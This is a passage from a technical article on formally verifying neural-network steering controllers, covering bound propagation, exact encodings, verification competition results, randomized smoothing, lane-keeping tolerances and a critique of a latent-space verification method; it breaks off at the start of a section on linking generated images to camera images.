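Neurify also splits units, starting with those whose inputs most strongly influence the output, and passes each part to a linear-programming solver. If the solver returns a possible counterexample, Neurify runs the network on it, because the point may violate the property in the relaxed problem but not in the real network. Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 images. With pixel changes of up to 5, linear relaxation alone left 58 images undecided, and splitting reduced this to 12.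 With changes of up to 10, splitting reduced the number of undecided images only from 100 to 90.

### Exact encodings

A mixed-integer program describes the network without any approximation. It gives each undecided unit a switch a that can be only 0 or 1:

$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,a,\quad h\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

If a = 1, these inequalities force h = z and z ≥ 0. If a = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The example has two such switches, one each for h₁ and h₂. Turning on only h₁ gives y = 1 − s for s ≥ 0.5, and turning on only h₂ gives y = s for s ≤ 0.5. The other two combinations are possible only at s = 0.5. A solver that minimizes and then maximizes y therefore finds its exact limits, 0 and 0.5.

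If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities describe the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, which gives the linear relaxation again. Requiring a to be a whole number makes the encoding exact, but the worst-case solving time then grows exponentially with the number of undecided units. Good values of l and u help by leaving fewer units undecided. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the methods above, uses mixed-integer programs in this way for smaller networks.

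Satisfiability solvers treat the states of the units as logical variables and search for a combination that violates the property. When they find that a combination is impossible, they record a rule that excludes it from the rest of the search. In the example, the inputs of h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive, and a solver has to derive this only once. NeuralSAT combines such rules with bounds like CROWN's.

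Older exact solvers were slow even on tiny networks. Wang and colleagues compared Neurify with Reluplex, a solver from 2017, on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one property, Reluplex took more than 443,000 seconds, about five days, while Neurify took 459 seconds.

### A steering network in pixel space

Wang and colleagues also applied Neurify to a steering network modeled on NVIDIA's DAVE-2. The network had 10,276 ReLUs, only two convolutional layers, and 30,000 input values per image. Its steering command had to stay within 30 degrees of the command for the original image. They took ten random images per setting and gave Neurify an hour for each case. The table shows the results when every pixel could change independently by up to ε, which appears to be on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

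| ε | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Brightness changes, which shift all pixels by the same amount, were much easier to verify. Neurify proved the property for all ten images with changes of up to 10, though the property failed on every image when pixels could change independently by that much. It proved the property for three images at 70 and one at 100. Across all settings, which also included contrast and a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, Neurify proved 80 cases, refuted 82 and left 58 undecided.

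A faster verifier could reduce the undecided cases at ε = 1 and 2, but certifying that network at 8/255 would have required retraining it.

The limit of 30 degrees was also generous. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) describes stricter properties for another driving network, DroNet. These allow a deviation of only 10 degrees when pixels change by up to 2. With a tighter limit, some proved properties become refuted or undecided, so a solved fraction is hard to interpret without knowing the limit.

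### What current verifiers can decide

The main comparison of verifiers is an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, running on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 cases on that year's main track. In 2026 it decided 3,164, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report: 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. (The competition labels a proved property "unsat", the reverse of Parameshwaran and Wang's usage.)

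The 2026 track had 3,373 cases, so the winner decided roughly 94% of them. This rate is weaker evidence about camera networks than it appears, because almost a third of the cases, 1,080, concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The track also includes harder image networks, such as residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, for which the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify.

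SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives a rough idea of how much the refinements contribute. It runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The lack of splitting doesn't explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks.

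Results for six convolutional image classifiers are more informative for camera images. Their developer trained the classifiers to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each.

| Images and pixel limit | Network | Correct on clean images | Proved correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
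| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, close to the 5,120 of the small driving images in Parameshwaran and Wang. At 8/255, the verifier decides nearly every image, but the networks classify only 57% of clean images correctly. At 2/255, the networks classify clean images much more accurately, but the verifier leaves a larger share undecided. For the wide network at 2/255, the true share of provable images could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

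Neither competition report describes a benchmark that verifies a road-steering network while camera pixels vary freely. The closest benchmarks verify a simplified object detector on 52-by-52 images, traffic-sign classifiers with weights of only +1 and −1, and an aircraft taxiing controller. The controller's images come from a generative network with four inputs, so the verifier computes bounds over those four numbers. The competition is therefore only indirect evidence about steering. Steering should be somewhat easier to verify than classification, because a steering command needs only one lower and one upper limit, while a classifier needs a comparison with every other class. Larger images and more undecided units make verification harder. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, use batch normalization instead of layer normalization, and are verified with a pixel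 limit of 1/255, so the results are weak evidence about the large transformers in recent driving systems.

The competition also shows how far practical verifiers can fall short of soundness. In 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. In 2026 they checked counterexamples in one fixed software environment. They counted incorrect results and missing counterexamples together, and found one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. Vibecheck, which placed second, had none recorded, although an AI system wrote its code over two months. But these counts include a wrong proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. The organizers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

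### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the controller to avoid having to bound the network. For each camera image, the vehicle makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all the copies, and steers by the mean or median of the resulting commands. The certificate covers only this smoothed controller, not the original network F running alone.

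The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images. If an attacker shifts an image by an L2 distance of at most r, an event with probability p before the shift has a probability of at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma\right)$$

after it, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For r = σ, a probability of 50% can rise to at most 84%. The median command on the shifted image must therefore lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the commands on the unshifted one. If those percentiles are −0.04 and 0.05, a steering limit of ±0.10 holds. The mean gives a weaker result: for commands between −1 and 1 with a mean of 0, the same shift could move it by up to 0.68.

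This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights or architecture, so smoothing works for networks far too large for bound propagation. However, the vehicle's computer can only estimate percentiles from a finite number of copies. With 1,000 copies and a confidence of 99.9%, the limits would have to come from roughly the 12th and 88th percentiles of the sample. At 30 frames per second, with a new certificate for each frame, that confidence level allows an average of one invalid certificate about every 33 seconds. The command may still be correct when its certificate is invalid, and using more copies can make invalid certificates much rarer. The command that the car executes is also an estimate of the true median, so its sampling error needs a margin too.

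The limits also cover only small changes when an attacker alters every pixel. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over 5,120 pixels can move each one by 0.0035, less than one intensity step of 1/255. Covering changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel would take an L2 radius of 2.24, nine times σ, and at that ratio the percentile limits are useless. A larger σ would hide the road. Even at 0.25, the noise is almost as strong as the difference in brightness between asphalt (0.5) and a lane marking (0.8), so the network needs training on noisy images to steer at all.

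Bound propagation runs before the drive and adds nothing to the controller's run time. Smoothing with 1,000 copies per frame requires a controller that handles 30 frames per second to run its network 30,000 times per second.

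## From a steering limit to a lane-keeping verdict

A verifier can prove that fog changes the steering command by at most 0.01. To determine whether the car stays in its lane, we also need to know how large a steering error the lane allows and how long the error lasts. In September 2026, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher derived a steering tolerance from the lane's dimensions and compared the resulting certificates with simulated drives.

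### Two roads and four networks

The team used two roads from the CARLA simulator, a highway in Town04 and a road in Town06 that they call arterial. CARLA's *Town 6* page describes a low-density town with large roads of four to six lanes. Straight sections make up 74–79% of the arterial route and 51–56% of the highway route, but the arterial route has sharper curves, with a minimum radius of 22–27 m compared with 45–63 m on the highway.

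For each road, the team trained two of the four small student networks described earlier. The *clear-trained* network learned only from clear images, and the *mixed-trained* network also learned from images with fog, night and low sun. Before verifying a network, they required it to stay in its lane in every condition it had trained on.

At each camera position, the team split the segment from the clear image (s = 0) to the full condition (s = 1) into 16 parts and used CROWN to bound the steering over each part.

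### The steering tolerance

The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centered car can drift sideways by

$$e=\frac{3.500-2.164}{2}=0.668\ \text{m}$$

before its side reaches the edge of the lane. Suppose the steering angle is wrong by a constant δ, in radians. In the simplest standard model of a car, the heading then turns by vδ/L radians per second, where v is the speed and L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles). After t seconds the heading is off by vδt/L, so the car is moving sideways at v²δt/L meters per second, and it has drifted by v²δt²/(2L). If the error lasts for T seconds, it uses up the whole margin e when

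$$\delta_{\text{tol}}=\frac{2Le}{v^2T^2}=\frac{2\cdot 3.005\cdot 0.668}{8.9408^2\cdot 1.85^2}=0.0147\ \text{rad}=0.84^\circ .$$

The network outputs steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.84/70, or 0.0120 of full steering.

The lane, the car and the speed determine every number in this formula except T, which Ghalan and colleagues call the reaction horizon. T represents how long a steady steering error lasts before the controller responds to the off-center view of the road and steers back. The researchers fitted T to the steering bias at which the car began to leave the lane in highway laps, and used the resulting 1.85 seconds on both roads.

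The speed of 8.9408 m/s is 20 miles per hour, which is slow for a highway. Because the tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, it would be about 0.0011 at 65 miles per hour with the same horizon. A certificate for 20 miles per hour doesn't apply at normal highway speeds.

### One bad frame and a lasting bias

The tolerance applies to an error that lasts. A single wrong frame hardly moves a car, so an attacker has to manipulate many frames in a row. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which describes an attack on commercial lane-centering systems, reports that one production system can change its steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Even if one manipulated frame leads to a command of 90 degrees, the steering turns by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, and at 45 miles per hour the car moves sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters.

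Besides rejecting good networks, the worst-frame criterion that Ghalan and colleagues dropped ranked two of the test cases in the wrong order, which no other threshold could have repaired. For the average that replaced it, they take, at each camera position p, the difference between the steering at strength s and the same network's steering on the clear image, and average over all P positions:

$$\Delta_p(s)=F(x_p(s))-F(x_p(0)),\qquad \bar\Delta=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p).$$

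The team certifies a network if no choice of the strengths s₁, …, s_P moves this average outside ±0.0120. To check this, the verifier bounds the largest deviation at each position and averages the results. Splitting matters more here than refining CROWN. With four parts per position instead of 16, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance, while the slower α-CROWN barely improved the bounds.

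An average can hide errors when those to the left cancel those to the right, even if they occur a mile apart. This can't happen in the proof. The deviation is zero at strength s = 0, so the worst combination of strengths has s = 0 wherever the condition would push the steering the other way. But cancellation can affect the average for a fixed strength, such as full fog along the whole road.

The other way is dilution, which affects the proof too. The arterial's 133 camera positions lie eight control steps apart. Suppose the steering is wrong by 13 times the tolerance at ten consecutive positions and correct everywhere else. The average error is then 0.98 times the tolerance, and the network passes. At 30 control steps per second, the car takes 2.7 seconds to cover those ten positions, but an uncorrected error of that size would take it out of its lane in about half a second.

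Short, large errors of this kind do cause crashes. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving networks in CARLA and compared their steering errors on recorded images with their driving. Two networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A measure that added up errors over successive frames predicted success no better than the plain absolute error, although Codevilla and colleagues, like Ghalan's team, had expected a steady bias to matter more than random noise.

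The derivation of the tolerance requires averaging over each 1.85-second stretch of road rather than over the whole route. A criterion that did this would be stricter and could reuse the bounds that the verifier already computes at each position. It might also reject some networks that drive well, as the worst-frame criterion did.

In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) convert errors into drift differently. They apply the steering that results from one frame, then let a simulated controller follow the true lane center and record how far the car strays. Ghalan and colleagues' tolerance is based on the error persisting for 1.85 seconds, while Sato and Chen assume that every later frame is correct. Across four types of lane detector, the single-frame estimate correlated with the drift in closed-loop simulation, but in some settings the correlation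 was only 0.38. The estimate is therefore useful for comparing detectors but too weak to decide whether a particular car stays in its lane.

### Certificates and drives compared

The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane center in each closed-loop drive, with the verifier's verdict. The limit is 0.67 m, and "refused" means the team could not issue a certificate.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
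|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 m | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

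The clear column has no verdicts because certificates there are vacuous. The deviation is measured from the clear image, so in clear conditions it is zero however badly the network steers. Ghalan and colleagues point this out and rely on the clear drives to show that the network steers well.

In the remaining 12 cases, the verdict matches the driving result in all six on the highway and four of the six on the arterial. No certified network left its lane, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because four of the five certificates went to mixed-trained networks, which the team would not have verified if they had failed to drive in those conditions. Only the certificate for the clear-trained network in highway fog could have turned out wrong.

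A much simpler rule is to predict that each network stays in its lane in the conditions it trained on and leaves it in all others. This rule is right in 11 of the 12 cases, one more than the verifier. It fails only for the clear-trained network in highway fog. The verifier certified that network and refused to certify its counterpart in arterial fog, and both verdicts matched the drives. That distinction is the study's best evidence that the bounds contain information about driving that the training conditions don't.

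The verdicts are also a poor guide to how close a car came to the edge of its lane. The mixed-trained arterial network was certified for low sun, where it used the entire margin, but not for night, where it drove better than in clear conditions.

### Failures between the tested conditions

The table shows the clear-trained network's average steering bias on the arterial as a multiple of the tolerance, so any value above 1 is too large.

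| Condition | Bias at full strength | Worst bias at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 |

The larger bias occurs partway between the clear image and the full condition, so only a check of the whole segment finds it. An engineer who checked only the full conditions would have certified the network for both. On the highway, however, no intermediate strength was worse than the full condition.

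Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate strengths to explain why the network left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. But the laps took place at full strength (s = 1), where the bias was well inside the tolerance, so a large bias at s = 0.41 can't explain those failures. It is more natural to conclude that the criterion missed the failures that actually happened, and that the refusals were correct because of a different weakness of the same network.

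Similarly, on the highway, the clear-trained network left its lane in low sun, although no single strength pushed its average bias outside the tolerance. The team could refuse the certificate only because a combination of strengths that varied along the road pushed the average outside it. So in three of the five cases in which a car left its lane, the average bias in the condition it was driving through would have been within the tolerance. This could be because biases cancelled out or were diluted in the average along the route. The camera positions could also explain it, because the certificate covers views from fixed positions along the route, and once a car starts to drift, its camera records other views.

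Tests elsewhere also show that the perturbation strength with the largest steering error is not always the one at which the car crashes. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that one camera perturbation affected the model most at intensity 4, but the drive failed only at intensity 5. Across the perturbations it tested, however, failures were not limited to the highest strengths.

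Nobody has yet driven the arterial network at the two intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence for such failures preliminary and propose a separate series of drives. It isn't obvious what fog those drives should use, because s = 0.41 is a blend of two rendered images, which has no corresponding fog density or visibility. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), fog strength is instead a scattering coefficient tied to visibility, with 0.3 corresponding to about 500 meters and 0.7 to about 100. Ghalan and colleagues had good reason to drop the physical fog formula, because their network overreacted to it, but that doesn't show that the network reacts to a blend as it would to thin fog.

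### Networks that drive cleanly but get no certificate

For the mixed-trained arterial network in fog and at night, the bias was within the tolerance at every fixed strength. The network still failed verification because the proof allows the strength to change from one camera position to the next. As counterexamples, the team found sequences of strengths along the road that brought the average to 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and −1.210 times at night.

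CARLA renders a condition at one strength along the whole road, so no simulated lap could have contained those sequences. Ghalan and colleagues reply that they meant the proof to cover more cases than the simulated laps. Fog does come in banks, and street lamps brighten only parts of a road at night, but the worst sequence can jump between clear air and dense fog from one camera position to the next, which real fog doesn't do.

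The verifier could instead require the same strength at every position. For each of the 16 parts of the range, it would average the bounds over all positions, then take the worst of the 16 averages. This needs no new calculation at the individual positions, and with tight enough bounds it would certify the mixed-trained network in fog and at night. But it would also certify the clear-trained highway network in low sun, where that network left its lane. The unrealistically large set therefore compensates for a criterion that is too lenient at any one strength.

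The refusal may be a useful warning, at least in fog. The larger network that the students imitate strayed by up to 0.51 m in fog on the arterial, about three quarters of the margin. The team also trained 16 more mixed networks for the arterial and tested them against a stricter driving requirement. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

### How much depends on the tolerance

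Agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than agreement on the arterial, because the team fitted the reaction horizon to highway lane departures. They reply that no highway verdict changes across a range of horizons whose longest value is 1.7 times its shortest. The range includes 1.5 seconds, roughly how long human drivers take to react to a surprise. The tolerance depends on the square of the horizon, so it could vary almost threefold without changing a highway verdict. The agreement therefore can't have come from tuning the horizon to a precise value.

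On the arterial, some of the results are much more sensitive to the horizon. With a horizon of 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the bias of 1.01 in fog falls just inside the tolerance. Below about 1.68 seconds, both sequences that led to the mixed-trained network being refused also fall inside it. Only the failure at intermediate low sun, at 1.87 times the tolerance, would remain with a horizon of 1.5 seconds. The horizon was also fitted on the highway's gentler curves and may not suit the arterial's sharper ones.

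Other reasonable choices give different tolerances. *Dirty Road Can Attack* counts an attack as successful if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. It puts the required drift at 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road. With Ghalan and colleagues' car and speed, those figures would give tolerances of 0.0072 and 0.0028 instead of 0.0120.

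The margin of 0.668 m also assumes that the car is centered when the error begins. On the arterial, the mixed-trained network strayed up to 0.40 m from center in clear conditions, which leaves 0.27 m. If the fog or glare began at that point of the road, the tolerance would be only about 0.005. Ghalan and colleagues use the clear drives to check clear driving separately, but a network can pass that check, stay within the steering limit, and still leave its lane when the two errors add up. To rule this out, a proof has to track the car's position from frame to frame, which requires a model of what the camera sees from each position.

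## Building a verifier on a latent model of clean images

A VAE trained on driving images is a simple model of what a camera records. It can generate road views that lie between the recorded ones, so a verifier can cover a continuous range of views instead of a list of frames. However, it doesn't link an image to the car's position. Parameshwaran and Wang built a verification method, SEVIN, on such a model. Its basic version uses only clean images.

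SEVIN is designed to prove statements about a whole kind of road view, for example that the controller never steers right in a left-hand bend. A pixel ball can't represent all left-hand bends, because frames from two different bends may differ strongly in thousands of pixels, and nobody has a formula in pixel values for "a left-hand bend". SEVIN uses a region of the latent space instead.

### From recorded frames to a region of latent space

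Parameshwaran and Wang recorded front-camera images on a two-lane track in the CARLA simulator, each paired with the steering command at that moment. Both the VAE and the controller are trained on this one dataset, so neither has training examples of any kind of road missing from it.

The starting distribution for the VAE's eight latent variables is a mixture of K = 16 Gaussians,

$$p(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,\mathcal N(z\,|\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad \sum_k s_k=1.$$

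With 16 centers instead of one, different kinds of view can settle in different places.

The steering command doesn't appear in either the reconstruction term or the divergence term of the training objective, so images with similar commands end up close together only if they also look alike. As evidence that images with similar commands do end up close together, Parameshwaran and Wang present a two-dimensional t-SNE projection in which they form clusters. t-SNE keeps close neighbors together but distorts larger distances, so the projection can't show whether two groups overlap in the original eight dimensions.

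Eight variables is a small number for a road scene. Baheri, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Vision-Based Autonomous Driving*, used 128 for 128-by-128 color images from CARLA. They trained a lane-keeping controller on those variables but did not verify it. Even with 128 variables, they thought the compressed description would be of limited use for complex driving tasks.

The next step is to group the latent points by steering. In Parameshwaran and Wang's worked example, one group contains the points with commands between 0.02 and 0.20. They take 1,000 points z₁, …, z₁₀₀₀ from the group, all within two standard deviations of its mean, and compute their *convex hull*, the smallest set that contains the points and every straight line between any two of its members:

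$$C=\Big\{\sum_j\lambda_j z_j:\ \lambda_j\ge 0,\ \sum_j\lambda_j=1\Big\}.$$

The convex hull of finitely many points is a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces. Finally, the polytope is enlarged by 0.05 in every direction to allow for slight variations.

The limit of two standard deviations may exclude far more than the roughly 5% of values it would exclude for a single Gaussian variable, because Parameshwaran and Wang write it as a distance in the full latent space, ‖z − μ‖ ≤ 2σ. If a group formed a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in each of the eight variables, only 14% of it would lie that close to the center. With σ = 1, the enlargement by 0.05 raises this to at most 16%. If σ instead describes the spread of the whole cloud, the limit excludes much less.

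### Joining the decoder to the controller

Parameshwaran and Wang then verify the combined network H(z) = F(D(z)). The idea of joining the networks is older than SEVIN. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) describes two earlier works that placed an autoencoder in front of a network to check the network's output over interpolations in the latent space.

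They give H to α,β-CROWN. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the tool reaches a verdict on a joined network of this kind. To prove that H(z) is never positive, it has to show that −H(z) never falls below zero. It computes a linear bound in the latent variables,

$$-H(z)\ \ge\ \sum_i a_i z_i+b \qquad\text{whenever } \ell_i\le z_i\le u_i \text{ for every } i.$$

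If the smallest value of the right-hand side is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise the tool splits the region, which is practical here because halving the range of each of the eight variables gives only 256 parts. Li and colleagues report that the tool can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. The disadvantage is that putting the decoder's layers before the controller's makes the network deeper, which may loosen the bounds.

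### Five specifications and their results

Parameshwaran and Wang test two controllers, the NVIDIA-style NvidiaNet and ResNet18. They verify two "safety" specifications, which concern only the direction of steering, and three "performance" specifications, which also limit the size of the steering command. Negative commands steer left. The times are for clean data.

| Specification | Commands in the group | Required for every z in its polytope | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
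|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ (safety) | negative | H(z) ≤ 0 | holds, 0.42 s | holds, 0.63 s |
| φ₂ (safety) | positive | H(z) ≥ 0 | holds, 0.44 s | holds, 0.70 s |
| φ₃ (performance) | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.4 ≤ H(z) ≤ −0.1 | holds, 0.41 s | holds, 0.68 s |
| φ₄ (performance) | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.1 | holds, 0.37 s | holds, 0.57 s |
| φ₅ (performance) | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.4 | holds, 0.64 s | holds, 0.82 s |

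All ten results in Parameshwaran and Wang's paper are labeled "SAT", which means that the specification holds. Their "UNSAT" means only that it was not shown to hold. The usual label for a proved property is "unsat" because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the specification file describes a counterexample and the tool reports whether one exists. For φ₁, the file would describe a point z in the region with H(z) > 0, so "unsat" would mean that the property holds.

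The two safety specifications, φ₁ and φ₂, are weak on their own. A controller that always outputs zero satisfies both, as well as φ₄, but would drive off the road at the first bend. Only φ₃ and φ₅ rule it out, because they require a minimum amount of steering in bends.

The performance specifications still allow large errors. Where the correct command is −0.4, a controller that outputs −0.1 is off by 0.3 but satisfies φ₃. If the commands are on CARLA's usual scale from −1 to 1, this error is 25 times the tolerance of 0.0120 that Ghalan and colleagues derived for a lasting error at 20 miles per hour. The comparison is rough because their car and road were different, but a controller that leaves its lane could satisfy all five specifications.

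### The command that defines a group

SEVIN can certify correct steering only if its groups are correct, the points between the samples are labeled correctly, the verifier covers the whole polytope, and the generated images are linked to camera images. The objections below come from analyzing the paper's definitions, except those attributed to a published criticism.

Parameshwaran and Wang define the groups in two incompatible ways. In their description of the data, an image's label is the command recorded in the simulator. In their formula for the group of images with commands in the range A, the label is the controller's own output:

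$$X_A=\{x\in X:\ F(x)\in A\}.$$

φ₁ compares the controller with an outside standard when it uses recorded commands. With the formula, the controller itself determines which images count as left turns, so a wrong controller can pass verification.

If a controller F satisfies all five specifications, so does the reversed controller that outputs −F(x), even though it steers left in every right-hand bend and would leave the road in the first bend. Under the formula, the right-hand bends move to the group with negative commands, where φ₁ requires −H(z) ≤ 0. This inequality holds because it is the same as φ₂ for the original controller. φ₃ and φ₅ swap in the same way, and φ₄ is symmetrical. A controller that always outputs zero also passes, because the groups for bends are then empty and there is nothing to check in them.

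A proof under the formula would still be useful, because it would show that the controller reacts to generated images as it did to the recorded images they came from. That would establish that the controller is consistent, but not that it steers correctly. The labels recorded in the simulator suggest that Parameshwaran and Wang intended the outside standard, and the method allows it. Anyone repeating the work should replace F(x) in the formula with the recorded command.

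### Points between the samples

Even with recorded commands, only the encodings of recorded images have labels, and nearly all points in the polytope lie between those encodings. Parameshwaran and Wang use two lemmas to extend the labels to the points in between.

The formula for the polytope uses encodings of recorded images, but the text describes drawing random points from the Gaussian mixture and keeping those that belong to the group. A random point has no recorded frame and so no recorded command. Lemma 1 is supposed to close this gap by showing that, for every command, the latent points with that command have a positive probability. The proof integrates the density p(z) over a finite set of encodings, but that integral is zero, just as the probability of drawing exactly 0.5 from a Gaussian is zero. The lemma would be true if every point near an encoding shared its command, but that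 is an additional assumption. Decoding a random point and running the controller on it would also supply a label, but would bring back the problem of the controller certifying itself.

In Lemma 2, Parameshwaran and Wang claim that any point in the polytope decodes to an image whose command lies in the group's range. They argue that because each sample's command is in the range and the range is an interval, a weighted average of the samples also has a command in the range. This holds only if averaging latent points keeps the correct command within the range of those points' commands, and neither the decoder nor the training objective guarantees that.

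Suppose that the correct command for a decoded image is 0.1 − z₁², where z₁ is the first latent variable. The points z₁ = −0.5 and z₁ = 0.5 both have the command −0.15, a left turn. These could be left-hand bends seen from two different lanes. The point halfway between them, z₁ = 0, is in the convex hull of the left-turn points, but its command is 0.1, a right turn.

With such a hull, the method rejects a controller that correctly steers right at z₁ = 0, because that controller violates φ₁. A controller that wrongly steers left there satisfies φ₁ at that point. If the labels in Lemma 2 are instead the controller's own outputs, the lemma claims that H(z) lies in A for every z in C, which is the property the verifier is supposed to prove.

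An engineer can partly test for this before running a verifier. For each recorded right-turn image, a linear program can determine whether its encoding is a weighted average of the left-turn samples. If it is, the left-turn polytope contains a known right turn, and the left-turn samples need several smaller polytopes instead of one. Finding no such image would be better evidence for Lemma 2 than a t-SNE plot, but it would not prove the lemma, because the points between the recorded ones remain unlabeled.

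### Polytopes and boxes

Parameshwaran and Wang do not explain how they passed an eight-dimensional polytope to α,β-CROWN. They wrote their specifications in VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verifiers, and describe it as a way to set bounds on each input and output. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) gives a typical example, with a lower and an upper limit for every input. Such limits describe a box, but the faces of a general polytope involve several variables at once. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB couldn't express linear arithmetic constraints. The second version appeared in 2026, a year after SEVIN.

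α,β-CROWN has a similar restriction. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes it as taking a box for the input region and allowing a polytope only for the output. Li and colleagues also define the input region as a box.

The simplest solution is to use the smallest box that contains the polytope. A proof over the box also holds for the polytope, so the method stays sound. But the box can be much larger than the polytope, especially in high dimensions. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) fills half of its enclosing square, while its eight-dimensional counterpart fills only 1/8!, or 1/40,320, of its enclosing cube. Even a ball that touches every side of an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

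*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes a related criticism of latent variables in general. It argues that because they have no physical meaning, engineers have to choose wide bounds for them and get far too large a set of images. SEVIN's polytopes partly avoid this problem because their limits come from encoded images. Giving the tool enclosing boxes instead would lose much of that advantage.

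The published results limit what the tool could have received. If the boxes for left turns and right turns overlapped, φ₁ and φ₂ would require the command to be both at most zero and at least zero, and therefore exactly zero, everywhere in the overlap. A trained controller is very unlikely to output exactly zero across a whole region. Since both specifications hold, the boxes probably don't overlap, which means that at least one of the eight latent variables has separate ranges for left turns and right turns. This could happen if that variable represents the road's curvature, but the training objective doesn't ensure this. Alternatively, the tool may have received something smaller than the enclosing boxes, perhaps boxes inside the polytopes, in which case the proofs don't cover the whole polytopes.

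By the same argument, the polytopes for φ₃ and φ₄ can overlap only where the command is exactly −0.1. As a car enters a bend, its command passes smoothly through −0.1 and successive frames look almost the same, so their encodings should lie close together. Enlarging both polytopes by 0.05 would tend to make them overlap there. If the tool received the enlarged polytopes, the limit of two standard deviations must have excluded many of the frames near the boundary. The certificates would then omit the start and end of a bend, where the command changes from one range to another.

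A small change to the last step of the calculation would avoid enclosing boxes in the final verdict. A linear function over a polytope is smallest at one of its corners, so the verifier can evaluate its linear bound at the sampled points and take the minimum. For a polytope enlarged by r in every direction, the smallest value is

$$\min_j\Big(\sum_i a_i z_{j,i}\Big)+b-r\,\|a\|_2 .$$

This formula also handles the rounded corners that the enlargement creates, and which no finite list of corners can describe exactly.

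The triangle shows how much the change can matter. Suppose the verifier has found −H(z) ≥ 0.15 − 0.1z₁ − 0.1z₂ for the enclosing square. This bound falls as low as −0.05 on the square, so the verifier can't prove φ₁ without splitting. If the real command at the corner (1, 1) is positive, the verifier will find a counterexample there, even though that corner is outside the triangle. At the triangle's three corners the linear bound is 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, so φ₁ holds on the whole triangle. The bound may still be looser than necessary because the verifier computed it for the square. Covering the polytope with many small boxes would tighten it, but the number of boxes grows quickly in eight dimensions.

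### From generated images to camera images

Parameshwaran and Wang's Theorem 1 connects the latent space to the image space:

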